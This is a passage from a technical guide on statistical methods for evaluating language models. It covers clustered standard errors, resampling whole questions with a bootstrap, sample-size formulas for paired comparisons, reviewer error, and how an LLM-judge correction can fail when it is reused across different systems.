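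*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on real tests. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage. Such adjustments still seem uncommon. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

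A bootstrap that resamples whole questions gives an interval without a special formula:

1. Draw as many questions as the review contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take all of its claims, and take the answers of both systems in a comparison.
3. Calculate the score, including any weighting or correction.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

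If the reviewers sampled passes and fails separately, the program should also resample them separately. The same method handles repeated runs and rephrased versions of a question.

### How many answers to review

For a single score, halving the margin takes about four times as many reviews. For a fixed total, the margin is smallest when the number of reviews in each group, passes or fails, is proportional to the group's share of all answers multiplied by √(*g*(1 − *g*)), where *g* is the share of the group that is good. In the example, this gives 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 for the passes and 0.4 × 0.43 = 0.17 for the fails, so the equal split was almost ideal. A small pilot review can provide rough values of *g*.

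A comparison needs more reviews than most people expect. If *d* is the share of questions on which two systems' labels differ and δ is the true gap, Miller's sample-size formula becomes, for single pass-or-fail labels,

number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − δ²) / δ².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. In the review of systems A and B, *d* was 0.17 and the observed gap was 0.07. Detecting a true gap of that size takes about 265 questions, so the 200 in the example gave only about a 68% chance of detecting it. Without pairing, each system would need about 700 questions. Detecting a gap of 0.03, with *d* unchanged, takes about 1,475 questions even with pairing.

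Published sample sizes may not apply to other cases. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human labels narrow the interval for a Rogan–Gladen estimate to less than 10 points. The judge in that example passes 30% of answers and has a specificity of 0.7, so the corrected rate is 0%, and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. If the same judge passed 50% of answers, 200 labels would give an interval roughly 20 points wide.

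### Reviewer errors and borrowed corrections

Every method here assumes that the reviewers' verdicts are correct. Suppose the reviewers in the 1,000-answer example accept every good answer but also a fifth of the bad ones. In the experiment with emissions tables, people missed a figure from the wrong year or category about that often. The reviewers' estimate of 64% would then correspond to a true rate of 55%, because 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.64, and 55% is below the interval of 59% to 69%. Reviewing more answers would narrow the interval but would not correct this error.

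Some answers may also have no single right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that making people choose one label may hide that they consider two reasonable, and that PPI inherits this problem. In their test on toxic comments, the usual way of choosing a model judge picked one that performed 34% worse than the judge chosen after allowing for this ambiguity. In a review of support, letting reviewers mark both labels as reasonable would show how much of the score depends on ambiguous cases.

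A correction measured on one system can also fail on another. In the earlier example, the rule recognized only 70% of system B's good answers. If the project corrects B's automatic score of 54% with the sensitivity measured on A, it gets 55% instead of the true 70%. B is really six points ahead of A, but the raw scores put it six points behind, and this correction puts it nine points behind.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

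| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared correction | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate corrections | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate corrections | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

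In biology, the judge had a *Y* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The shared correction therefore turned a true lead of about five points into an apparent deficit of 33, and its interval was entirely on the wrong side of zero. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided this false certainty, but their interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ estimated the correct direction, but its interval did not contain the true value.

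Fiedler recommends reporting *Y* for each system, and the difference in *Y* between systems, before trusting any corrected comparison. A large difference is a clear warning against using the same correction for both systems, but a small difference is not enough to justify doing so. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still put Qwen ahead with high confidence when the two models were practically tied. It is safer to review some answers from every system compared, even if that leaves fewer reviews for each.
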